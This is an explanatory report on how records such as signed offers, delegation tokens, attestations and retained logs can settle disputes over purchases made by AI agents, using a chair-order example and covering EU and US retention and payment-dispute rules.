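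The hotels compete, so none of them may see another's prices. Eberhardt and Habiba found that this reduces a shared record to three separate ones, with only the airline seeing all three. A firm that gets prices from several furniture sellers would need a separate signed exchange with each seller, rather than one shared log, for the same reason. Eberhardt and Habiba built and tested the messaging system, but not the part that handles commercial commitments.

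Two signatures add little if one operator controls both keys, as xkumakichi (2026) points out in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic ran the agents on both sides, so signatures from a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would both have depended on Anthropic's systems. Two separate companies can also sign a false record together. If the operator of the firm's agent took a secret commission from the seller, both might sign a record with an inflated price. The firm would need its own copies of the messages or a source outside the arrangement.

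### Signatures on the chair purchase

Signatures from both sides on the order alone would not have prevented the dispute over the chairs, because the order refers to "Supply Terms, version 4" only by name, and each side has a different file with that name. AP2's receipts have the same limitation, because they confirm the seller's order but not the text of the terms it refers to.

The order should therefore include the hash of the terms. Three short records would then be enough.

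| Record | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Seller | 200 chairs at $142 each, a total of $28,400; the full hash of the supply terms; the time the offer expires |
| Acceptance | The firm's agent | The hash of the offer; the firm's mandate |
| Confirmation | Seller | The hash of the acceptance; the delivery date |

Suppose the hash of the terms in the offer begins 8c41, which matches the seller's file, which includes clause 12. The firm can't blame a later edit, because its own acceptance contains the hash of that offer. If the hash instead begins 5e07, it matches the firm's file, which lacks the clause, and the seller can't suggest that the firm changed its log. Both sides should keep the three records and the terms file. The firm's harness should also check that the downloaded terms match the hash before the agent accepts.

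Sello could provide similar evidence if the seller supported it. Downloading the terms involves a request to the seller's system, so the seller would sign a receipt containing the hash of the file it sent. The firm would still need a signed acceptance to connect that file to the order.

If the seller offers no signatures, the firm's agent can attach the terms file to its acceptance and say that it accepts only on those terms. Emailing the acceptance would leave a copy with each side and a record at each mail gateway. The seller could claim that the attachment differed from its official terms, but it would have to explain why it shipped the chairs without objecting.

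Because the acceptance contains the mandate, the seller's signed confirmation would prove that its system had received the 200-chair limit and the one-week expiry before it confirmed the deal. Without that confirmation, the firm would have to look for evidence of what the seller knew in the seller's own files. None of this would settle whether "up to 200 chairs" gave the agent power to accept yearly orders.

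## Proving which agent and which software acted

Suppose chair prices rise after March 6 and the seller refuses to deliver, saying the order came from an impostor's agent. The firm says it placed the order, but it would have a reason to say so even if a stranger had placed it. The firm may have to show that a known operator's agent sent the request, that the agent was acting for this firm, and that the agent was running its approved software and model. Evidence for one of these claims may not prove the others.

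### Signed web requests

Ordinary web traffic is poor evidence of who sent it, because a program can identify itself by any name and many customers of a cloud company may share the same network addresses. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to let agents sign their requests to merchants. It builds on Web Bot Auth, a general method for signing automated web traffic.

The agent's developer registers with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. When the agent visits a shop, it signs the shop's domain and the address of the page. The signature also covers the time of creation, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, a tag for browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is a value the agent uses only once. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list the checks that the network company Cloudflare runs for merchants:

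1. Find the signature and its description in the request.
2. Get the public key from the directory or a saved copy.
3. Confirm that the signature has not expired.
4. Confirm that the nonce has not appeared recently.
5. Check the tag for browsing or paying.
6. Rebuild the exact text that the agent signed.
7. Verify the signature with the public key.

The nonce prevents replay, in which someone copies a genuine request and sends it again. The signature is still valid, but Cloudflare can detect the copy because the nonce has been used before. Cloudflare's sample signature lasts an hour, so the check works only if Cloudflare stores each nonce for at least that long.

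Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says merchants can verify both that an agent is legitimate and that it has the user's permission. But *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF draft of Web Bot Auth, says a valid signature alone proves only that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't prove who operates the agent or whether anyone authorized the request.

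The signature may not cover the order. Web Bot Auth only requires the signature to cover the site's domain, and Cloudflare's sample adds the page's address. The quantity and price are usually in the body of the request, which neither signature covers. A compromised server that handled the request on its way to the seller could therefore change 20 chairs to 200 without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the agent can include a hash of the body in what it signs. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a purchasing agent should always do it.

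Operators also replace their keys, so by the time of a dispute the directory may no longer list the key from March. The seller should save the directory's response with the signed request. If Cloudflare checked the request, its log could be an independent record.

### Linking the agent to its principal

One operator may run agents for thousands of customers. An impostor could open an account with the same operator in the firm's name, and their requests would carry genuine signatures.

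Visa's protocol lets agents send information about the customer and the payment. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* explains that the agent signs this information with the same key as the request, so the signature alone shows only what the agent's side said about its customer. Mastercard tells merchants testing its parallel system to validate a separate ID token for the consumer. That token is better evidence if someone other than the agent's operator issued it.

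A delegation credential is a signed statement that a particular user has given a particular agent permission for a task. One form is an OAuth token with separate fields for the user and the agent. For the chair purchase, the token might contain the following.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The firm's identity server, which signs the token |
| User | The firm's purchasing manager |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, identified by its public key |
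| Permission | Order office chairs |
| Recipient | The seller's ordering system |
| Expiry | March 10 |

If the agent logged in with the manager's password, the seller's records would not distinguish the manager from the software. Many firms have this problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations give their agents independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Sellers' systems may not require identification either. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a single chain of tokens for identity, permission and the history of delegation, cites a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which required authentication.

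When one agent delegates to another, a new token can add the second agent and keep the link to the user. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked for this in three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of them traced an agent's authority back to a human or narrowed it when the agent delegated.

Dantuluri and Sundi, who sell a product in this field, also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over the second agent. The attacker could perform all 8,100 available actions with an unrestricted shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with tokens limited to the second agent's task. The size of the difference depends on the simulated environment, but it shows why a narrow token is also better evidence, since a token that permits everything is weak evidence of whether the user wanted this order.

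A token that works for anyone who holds it is weak evidence of which agent acted, because a thief can copy it. Binding the token to the agent's own key or machine helps, but in one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, an attacker successfully used a stolen token by also presenting the machine's identity. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out only permitted operations, so an intruder who takes over the agent has no credentials to copy.

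Dantuluri and Sundi's system uses the same secret to create and check its tokens, so whoever runs it could forge a token after a dispute begins. A seller should prefer tokens with public-key signatures, which it can check but not create.

Anyone relying on a valid token also assumes that the manager had the power to delegate the purchase. *Provable Authority* proposes checking agents against the same versioned company record that governs human employees. The firm could then show what the manager had authority to buy on March 6, even if the manager has since changed jobs.

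### Remote attestation

A delegation credential identifies an agent by its key or name, but someone could have replaced the program that uses it. Remote attestation provides evidence of which program was running. It relies on a processor that keeps a signing key out of reach of ordinary software. For the chair purchase, it could work like this:

1. Before any deal, the operator publishes the hash of its approved program, which begins 7c1e. It ideally publishes the source code too, so that others can build the program and confirm the hash.
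2. When the machine starts the program, the protected processor measures the code by hashing it as it loads.
3. The seller's system, acting as the verifier, sends a random number called a challenge.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge together, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with 7c1e.

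The challenge stops the operator from reusing an old statement after changing the program. But a successful check shows only that the machine was running the approved program, not that the program sent this order. To link the order to the program, the program can create a new key pair inside the protected memory and have the processor include the public key in its signed statement. If the matching private key signs the order, the order came from the measured program, provided the program keeps that key secret.

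The seller has to make this check at the time of the purchase and save the result, because a later check only shows what the machine is running at that point. The measurement covers the code as it loaded, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program may leave the measurement unchanged.

Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by timing their work, exploiting bugs in their built-in software, and attaching equipment to the computer's memory. An attacker who obtains the signing key can sign a false statement that a machine is running 7c1e. Manufacturers issue fixes and revoke compromised keys, so the verifier should also check for outdated software and revoked keys.

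Attacks on the memory usually require physical access to the machine. This requirement offers little protection if the seller suspects the operator and the operator owns the machine. An operator that rents the machine from a cloud company would normally need that company's help to carry out the attack.

### What attestation doesn't prove about the model

The approved program may have run exactly as designed and still received false information, such as a wrong price on a web page.

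Genuine software can also make bad decisions. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television for a customer who had not stated every requirement. The models failed 42.8% of runs, and even the best ones passed 82.2%. Proof that a seller was dealing with a leading model would therefore be weak evidence that the purchase suited the buyer.

If the harness calls a model on another company's servers, attesting the harness doesn't prove which model answered. The harness can record the model's name from the reply, but the provider supplies that name and could have updated the model or substituted a cheaper one without changing it. A published description of the model doesn't prove which model answered either, because nothing in the description ties it to the model on the server.

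Attested inference closes this gap by running the model itself on protected hardware and including its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) in the measurement. The necessary hardware is available in 2026, including data-center graphics processors that support attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute requires a user's device to check a server's software before sending it a request. But replies from commercial models don't usually come with proof of which weights produced them. An attestation made for the agent's operator also helps the seller only if the operator saves it and passes it on.

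### Rerunning the agent

A party might try to test an agent's log by running the agent again. For example, the firm could give its agent the same offer and see whether it accepts. A different answer wouldn't prove that the log was false, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even with a fixed random seed.

This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In common computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles several users' requests together may add numbers in an order that depends on the other requests. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

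*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) requires the same model weights, software versions, seeds and environment for an exact rerun, and it processes one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. The operator also has to save everything the agent received, including the seller's messages and the responses from its tools. If someone else hosts the model, *Audita* does many reruns and reports a statistical result.

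To find out which agent's message caused a bad outcome, Audita removes or changes a message, reruns the events and checks whether the outcome still occurs. In the chair purchase, the firm could remove a sales message claiming that most buyers choose yearly orders. If the agent then consistently refused the reorder duty, the message probably influenced its decision.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents solving math problems, with three sets of 480 cases. The average error in dividing responsibility, measured against the correct division, was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.159 for the version of Audita that didn't see the correct math answers. Audita made no errors on CulpaBench, their benchmark of simulated robot accidents. It assigned no blame in 300 accidents without a culprit, while the language-model judges assigned blame every time.

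The perfect score is less impressive because CulpaBench also determines the correct answers by rerunning events under a similar definition of responsibility. The findings also depend on each agent's assigned duties. When Du and Chen changed only those duties, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of the cases they compared. Two firms would need to agree on their agents' duties before such a finding could do much to settle a dispute between them.

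NovaFabric, a recording system by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, by default reruns the agent's program using the saved model responses instead of calling the model again. This can test whether the harness would have turned those responses into an order, but not whether the model gave them, because the rerun would use a false response in the log just as it would a real one.

When NovaFabric reran ten test scenarios, it made no new calls to the model, but only two reruns finished within five minutes. The other eight got stuck because the system tried to contact the live tools instead of supplying their saved responses. With a purchasing agent, such a rerun might place the order again. NovaFabric has a safeguard that replaces tools with harmless substitutes if their recorded effects exceed a permitted level.

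The recordings were also incomplete. NovaFabric captured all 130 model calls and all 430 calls made through a common tool protocol, but on average only 65.2% of the types of evidence each scenario required. Some types were missing because it had no way to record them. An earlier version recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals, and reported no error. An operator should try a rerun soon after setting up its recording system, because a missing tool response can be impossible to recover a year later.

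### The alleged impostor

The firm's best evidence against the seller depends on what the seller thinks the impostor did.

| The seller's explanation | Evidence against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown program sent the order | A valid signature from a key that was in the directory on March 6 | Someone may have stolen the key |
| Someone resent or altered a genuine order | A nonce the seller had not seen before, and a signed hash of the order | Whether the agent was acting for the firm |
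| An impostor had an account with the same operator | A token from the firm's identity server that names the agent and the seller | Someone may have misused that server |
| A thief copied the agent's key or replaced its program | A saved attestation that the approved program created the key in protected memory | The processor may have had a flaw |

The seller should already hold most of these records, because its system received the request and the token. If it verified them on March 6 and then signed a confirmation, it would have to explain what it has learned since. The firm should keep copies too, because the seller would now benefit if the records were lost.

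The token would probably help the firm most. It connects the agent to the firm rather than just to the operator, and the seller can check it without the operator's help. To rely on the token, the seller needs reliable evidence that the key in it belongs to the firm's identity server, such as a copy of the key the firm supplied when it opened its account. Otherwise an impostor could have set up a server under the firm's name.

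Most firms won't have a saved attestation, but its absence doesn't suggest an impostor. Ordinary facts can supply much of the missing evidence. If the order specified the firm's usual warehouse and the $28,400 was paid from the firm's account, an impostor would have had little to gain.

Rerunning the agent would hardly help, because an impostor could have used the same model and prompt. Even an exact match with the March messages would show only that this software could have written them. Audita doesn't help either, because it assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, and the seller may be alleging that someone did.

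## How long to keep the records, and who may see them

The tokens, receipts and logs from the chair purchase can help settle a dispute only if someone still has them when it begins and the party that needs them can get them. Few laws require anyone to keep the records of an ordinary purchase by an AI agent. An EU rule sets a six-month minimum for keeping AI logs, but that is much shorter than the time allowed for bringing most contract claims.

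### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the rule, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The list doesn't include resolving a customer's dispute. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

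Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers, who use the systems professionally. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

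Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so a firm whose agent runs entirely on its supplier's servers may have no logs it must keep. Someone who uses an agent for private shopping isn't a deployer, so they have no duty to keep logs. A claimant could argue that logs from an agent that signs five-year contracts need to be kept for longer than six months, but the purposes listed in Article 12 give that argument little support.

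None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers update agents often, so providers and regulators may disagree about when an exemption has ended.

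### Why most shopping agents fall outside the rules

The list of sensitive uses, Annex III, covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes none of the listed uses. The list doesn't include buying chairs or answering questions about airfares.

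A sales agent is most likely to become high-risk by assessing customers' credit. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists a system that scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan as high-risk, but puts one that makes personalized offers outside the credit category if it plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. A shop's agent that decides whether a customer may pay in installments could therefore need logs. Moving the scoring into a separate agent wouldn't avoid this, because the draft guidelines assess linked agents as a whole. A check on whether a company can pay for 200 chairs would be outside the category.

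General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A general assistant that could also screen job applicants might therefore have to keep its logs of a purchase for six months, while a dedicated shopping agent making the same purchase might not have to keep any. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use.

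The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### US rules on electronic records

In the US, section 12 of UETA allows a firm to keep an electronic copy of a record that another law requires it to keep, as long as the copy is accurate and remains accessible. The Maine Legislature's *§9412. Retention of electronic records; originals* is one state's version. Section 12 sets no retention period and doesn't require anyone to keep an agent's log. A firm may use another company to store its records, but the copy must still meet both conditions.

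The federal E-SIGN Act, in the text published by GovInfo, requires a retained record to remain accessible to everyone with a legal right to see it, for as long as the law requires. The Act doesn't give a counterparty that right.

The official comment on section 12 warns that a firm may replace its computer systems within five to ten years and have to convert its old files. In Zhao's teaching example, the server log that might have shown an approval disappeared in a storage migration. A converted contract may satisfy section 12, but it will no longer match the hash in the log, so the firm should keep the original file too.

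Some industries have stricter rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep business communications for at least three years. FINRA, which oversees these firms, applies its rules regardless of the technology they use, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). McGuireWoods (2025) notes that FINRA's latest report emphasizes keeping communications with AI chatbots. A brokerage should therefore still have a record of a promise its agent made to a customer two years earlier.

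Even three years may be too short, because FINRA's arbitration rules allow claims up to six years after the event. The saved messages also may not show how the agent arrived at them. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* reports FINRA's warning that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace.

### How long a claim can take to arrive

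Suppose an agent buys goods on March 6 that arrive the same day, and its operator deletes the log on September 6. The table shows how late different claims could arise, assuming that any breach of contract happened on delivery.

| Claim | Time limit | Latest date | Six-month log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing error on a US consumer credit card | 60 days after the first statement that shows it | May 30, for a statement sent on March 31 | Available |
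| Chargeback under card-network rules | Often 120 days | July 4 | Available |
| Withdrawal from an EU consumer's online purchase, if the seller never explained the right | 12 months and 14 days after delivery | March 20, one year later | Gone for over 6 months |
| Faulty goods under EU consumer law | The fault must appear within two years of delivery | March 6, two years later | Gone for 18 months |
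| Breach of a US contract for goods | Four years in most states | March 6, four years later | Gone for 3½ years |
| Breach of an ordinary contract in England | Six years | March 6, six years later | Gone for 5½ years |

The statutory figures come from US Regulation Z, the EU directives on consumer rights and the sale of goods, section 2-725 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, and England's Limitation Act 1980. Keeping records for six months is enough for a prompt complaint about a payment, but for few other claims.

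The reorder duty in the chair purchase could require the firm to keep records much longer. If the firm first refuses to reorder a year after the purchase, the four years for bringing a claim would normally start then, so the seller could sue up to five years after the agent accepted the terms. If the duty has no end date, each later refusal might create a new claim. The firm should keep the offer, acceptance, terms and mandate for as long as the contract lasts, plus the time allowed for claims and a few more months, because a seller can file on the last day and notify the firm later.

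The two firms could shorten this period by contract. The Uniform Commercial Code lets the parties to a sale reduce the four years to as little as one, though they can't extend it.

### Why firms can't simply keep everything

An agent's log can contain a great deal about people who have no part in any dispute. A travel-booking agent's log might include a child's passport number, and a purchasing agent's might include the phone number of a seller's employee. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a specific purpose. A possible lawsuit over a completed purchase is a good reason to keep the acceptance and the terms, but a much weaker reason to keep every page the agent read while comparing hotels.

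People can also ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims, but a company that relies on this exception should be able to say which claim it has in mind. An erasure request can hurt the person who makes it. A customer who asks a shop to delete a chat may later need it to prove that the shop's agent promised a 90-day return period.

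Logs can also expose trade secrets. The log of the chair negotiation may contain confidential prices from the seller's competitors, and the operator may not want to reveal the instructions it gives its model. These are good reasons to restrict who sees a log, but they don't require anyone to delete it.

A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The firm could keep the records that define a deal until claims expire. After perhaps a year, it could delete abandoned searches and the model's written reasoning for all but large or unusual deals.

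### Keeping the proof and removing the content

Storing a hash instead of a document keeps most of the private content out of the record, but someone still has to keep the document. If only the seller keeps the supply terms, it might choose not to produce them.

Hashes of short values aren't private by themselves. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds, so anyone with a phone number's hash could find the number. The usual protection is to add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

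`c = H(r || v)`

Here `v` is the phone number, `r` is the salt and `c` is what goes in the log. A secret 128-bit salt makes the number infeasible to guess. To prove the number later, the firm reveals `v` and `r`, and anyone can recompute `c`. If the firm deletes both, `c` stays in the log and the hash chain still passes its checks.

If the harness hashes each field of an entry with its own salt, the firm can disclose fields selectively, for example by showing an auditor the price and quantity but not the employee's phone number. However, because the firm chooses what to reveal, it could show an acceptance and withhold the message that made it conditional. The other side should at least see how many entries and fields remain hidden.

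Another method is to encrypt the content of each deal with a separate key. The log's hashes cover the encrypted version, so destroying the key makes the content unreadable, even in backups, without breaking the hash chain. The operator must destroy every copy of the key and any secret that could recreate it. This is difficult in a system like Agent Flight Recorder, because its master secret can normally recreate a deleted key, but the operator may need that secret to read every other event.

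The counterparty may still have its own readable copy. Deleting a key can also look like destroying evidence, so the firm should record when it deleted each key and under which rule.

A legal hold suspends deletion once a party reasonably expects a dispute. It must cover every company that stores the records, including the agent's operator and its model provider. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt sent the screenshot about three months after using the chatbot, so a prompt hold could have saved a log that the airline deleted after six months, but not the log of a customer who first complained in month seven.

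Holds can also affect people outside the dispute. From May to September 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit.

### Who can get the log

A log that nobody can obtain is little better than a lost one. Zhao counts a claim as auditable only if the auditor can obtain the records. A private claimant often can't get them.

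The principal gets access to the operator's log mainly through the contract between them. A human agent in the US normally has to keep records of the principal's money and property and account for them. It is unclear whether a company that runs an AI agent has the same duty.

In 2025, consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude let users export their conversations. But a conversation history may lack the evidence a purchase dispute needs, such as the exact order the agent submitted or the terms it read. An export also won't include conversations the user has already deleted. A user who plans to rely on an export should make a small purchase first and check what the file contains.

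In the EU, individuals can request a copy of their personal data and should usually receive it within a month. This could help a customer who closed a chat window without saving what the company's chatbot had promised. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their dental records even though they wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. A company can withhold parts if disclosing them would harm other people's rights, including trade secrets. Only individuals have this right, so the chair-buying firm couldn't use it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection.

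A counterparty generally has no right to the other side's full log before a lawsuit unless a contract provides one. Regulators have more power, but only within their field. Under the European Union's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with the authorities, and its 2026 amendment lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market regulator. These powers don't entitle a seller to see a buyer's log. A court can order a party to produce its records and can limit who sees the confidential parts, but it can't restore records the operator has already deleted.

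The chair-buying firm should therefore have its operator send it the records of each purchase right afterwards, in their original format and with any keys needed to read them. Its contract should also require the operator to give notice before deleting any other logs, and to hand them over if the service closes or the firm changes supplier.

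## Resolving a disputed payment

A person whose agent buys the wrong thing will usually complain to their bank well before considering court. The bank has to fit the complaint into categories that predate AI agents.

### From complaint to decision

A card payment involves two banks, one that issued the card and one that serves the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the banks and sets the rules between them. A dispute normally goes through these steps:

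1. The cardholder tells the issuing bank what went wrong.
2. The bank chooses the network's closest category, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or goods that don't match their description.
3. The bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. This is the chargeback.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, typically within 30 to 45 days.
5. The issuing bank reviews the evidence and either drops the dispute or continues it.
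6. If the banks still disagree, one of them can ask the network to decide. The loser usually pays the network's fees, so few small purchases get this far.

The law determines whether the issuing bank must refund the cardholder, while the network's rules determine whether the bank can pass that loss on. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, the loss in a fraud dispute can move to the merchant unless the merchant has enough evidence that the cardholder authorized the purchase. A bank could therefore have to refund its customer even if it loses the chargeback.

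The choice of category affects what the merchant has to prove. Suppose an agent told to buy coffee beans buys a $180 coffee machine. If the bank treats this as fraud, the merchant needs evidence that the cardholder authorized the payment. If the bank treats it as goods that don't match their description, the merchant only has to show that it delivered the machine it advertised. Neither category deals with whether the customer wanted a machine. FBT Gibbons expects early disputes to depend on the nearest available category more than on legal doctrine.

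### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. Under its definition, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the consumer's instructions, so the consumer is fully liable for those transfers.

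Goodwin considers the matter largely settled for AI agents, while FBT Gibbons calls it an open question. Goodwin is probably right about a consumer who typed a debit card number into an agent's settings. The exclusion refers to a "person", and although an AI agent isn't one, the company that operates it is.

The argument is weaker for payment tokens that work only for one agent. Regulation E defines an access device as something the consumer may use to make transfers, and the consumer may have no way to use such a token directly. If the exclusion didn't apply, the dispute would depend on whether the agent had actual authority. The statute behind Regulation E requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorized, so the bank would need the consumer's exact instruction, which the agent's operator usually holds.

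The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a trade group's report on a symposium with regulators, merchants and consumer advocates, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, had not directly addressed the question as of FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (2026). The Bureau has been reconsidering who may request financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether that representative should owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. The outcome would affect which companies can run shopping agents, but not who pays for a wrong purchase.

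Under the exclusion, a dated notice to the bank, not just to the agent, is the most valuable record a consumer can have.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and card networks' rules generally reduce this to zero. However, use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied, or even apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

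A US appeals court applied the doctrine of apparent authority in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company let a pilot use its fuel card for its executives' flights, but the pilot also used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. The company had to pay because giving the pilot the card had made the pilot appear authorized to the fuel sellers. An agent that holds a valid card credential and ignores a private instruction is in much the same position, if courts treat software or its operator like the pilot.

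Consumers can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they or their "designee" did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. Under the official commentary, consumers can dispute deliveries that are late, in the wrong quantity or different from what the parties agreed, but not the quality of something they accepted.

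Goodwin expects consumers who dislike an agent's choice to present it as one of these failures. In the coffee machine example, the merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the delivery was as agreed. Whether the consumer accepted it depends on state law. A consumer who refuses delivery has a better argument than one who uses the machine for a week, but the merchant may reply that the agent was the consumer's designee and accepted on their behalf. Courts have not settled whether software can accept goods as a designee.

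These billing-error rights cover only consumer credit. A firm that buys chairs on a company card has to rely on the card network's rules and its own contract with the issuer.

### Bank transfers and UCC Article 4A

If the firm in the chair purchase pays the $28,400 by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. It covers business transfers and wire transfers, but not card payments. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as requiring a signature from a particular key. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves it complied in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

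The main exception applies only if the customer proves that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with its payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. A firm whose own agent sent the order can hardly prove this.

The bank must also follow any written restriction it has agreed to. The firm could therefore have the bank refuse transfers above $30,000 or to unfamiliar sellers. A dated copy of that restriction would be far more useful against the bank than the agent's prompt. The disputed duty to reorder wouldn't help the firm recover this payment from the bank, because the firm did owe the seller for the first 200 chairs.

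| Rule | Payment | Fact that usually matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Consumer debit card or electronic transfer | Whether the consumer supplied the means of access, and had told the bank to stop accepting transfers from that party |
| Regulation Z, unauthorized use | Credit card | Whether the user of the card had at least apparent authority |
| Regulation Z, billing error | Consumer credit card | What the merchant agreed to deliver, and whether the consumer or a designee accepted it |
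| UCC Article 4A | Business transfer or wire transfer | Whether the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

### What the card networks require of agents

Visa now has explicit rules for agents, which *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates to April 18, 2026. According to Goodwin, a company that lets users buy through agents must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction, and keep records of the transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the rules require an identity check and a payment token issued for this use.

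The newsletter of TinyFish, a software company, gives the most detailed account. It reports that the agent may use only criteria the cardholder set, and that the provider must disclose when the payment instructions expire. The provider must also keep its agreement with the cardholder on file for as long as their relationship lasts. Order confirmations, which show the goods, total price, currency and merchant's contact details, must be kept for at least 120 days. Goodwin's summary supports the general duty to keep records, but the 120-day figure comes from TinyFish.

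That period is too short for some purchases. Suppose an agent buys a ticket on January 10 for a flight on July 10. If the period starts at purchase, the provider could delete the confirmation after May 10, two months before the flight. A passenger who claims the airline never provided the flight can often start a chargeback until November 7, 120 days after the travel date.

TinyFish also quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Visa describes its rulebook as governing the financial institutions in its system, so the clause would normally bind a cardholder through an agreement with a bank or agent provider. Such an agreement can't waive consumers' rights under US Regulation E. The clause would still make it harder for a cardholder to win a fraud dispute by arguing only that the software chose the item.

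Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard sets its requirements for agents mainly through products such as Agent Pay, which uses registered agents and special tokens. In a dispute, banks and merchants have to apply by analogy Mastercard's older rules on stored cards and authentication.

Those older rules don't fit purchases by agents well. Networks distinguish payments the customer makes in person or online from later charges that the customer has already authorized a merchant to make. If an agent waits three weeks for a price to fall and then buys from an unfamiliar shop, the payment belongs in neither group, because the customer is absent and has no earlier transaction with the shop.

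### A missing category and weak evidence

Neither network's public guides had a dispute code for agents as of mid-2026, according to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*. The Mastercard guide TinyFish checked was dated May 2026. A cardholder who denies an agent's online purchase therefore uses the same fraud category as someone whose card number was stolen. The guides also have no dedicated field for a mandate's contents and no standard for presenting the agent's reasoning. A merchant may still attach a mandate, but the issuing bank has no specific rule for weighing it.

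The usual evidence is weaker when the buyer is an agent. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 lets a merchant answer a fraud claim by linking the purchase to earlier ones the cardholder didn't dispute, using details such as the device, network address, account and delivery address. Because agents often share network addresses, a match may show only that the same company's software made both purchases. The payment company RapidCents reports that Visa changed these rules for disputes processed from October 24, 2026, so merchants should check the current criteria.

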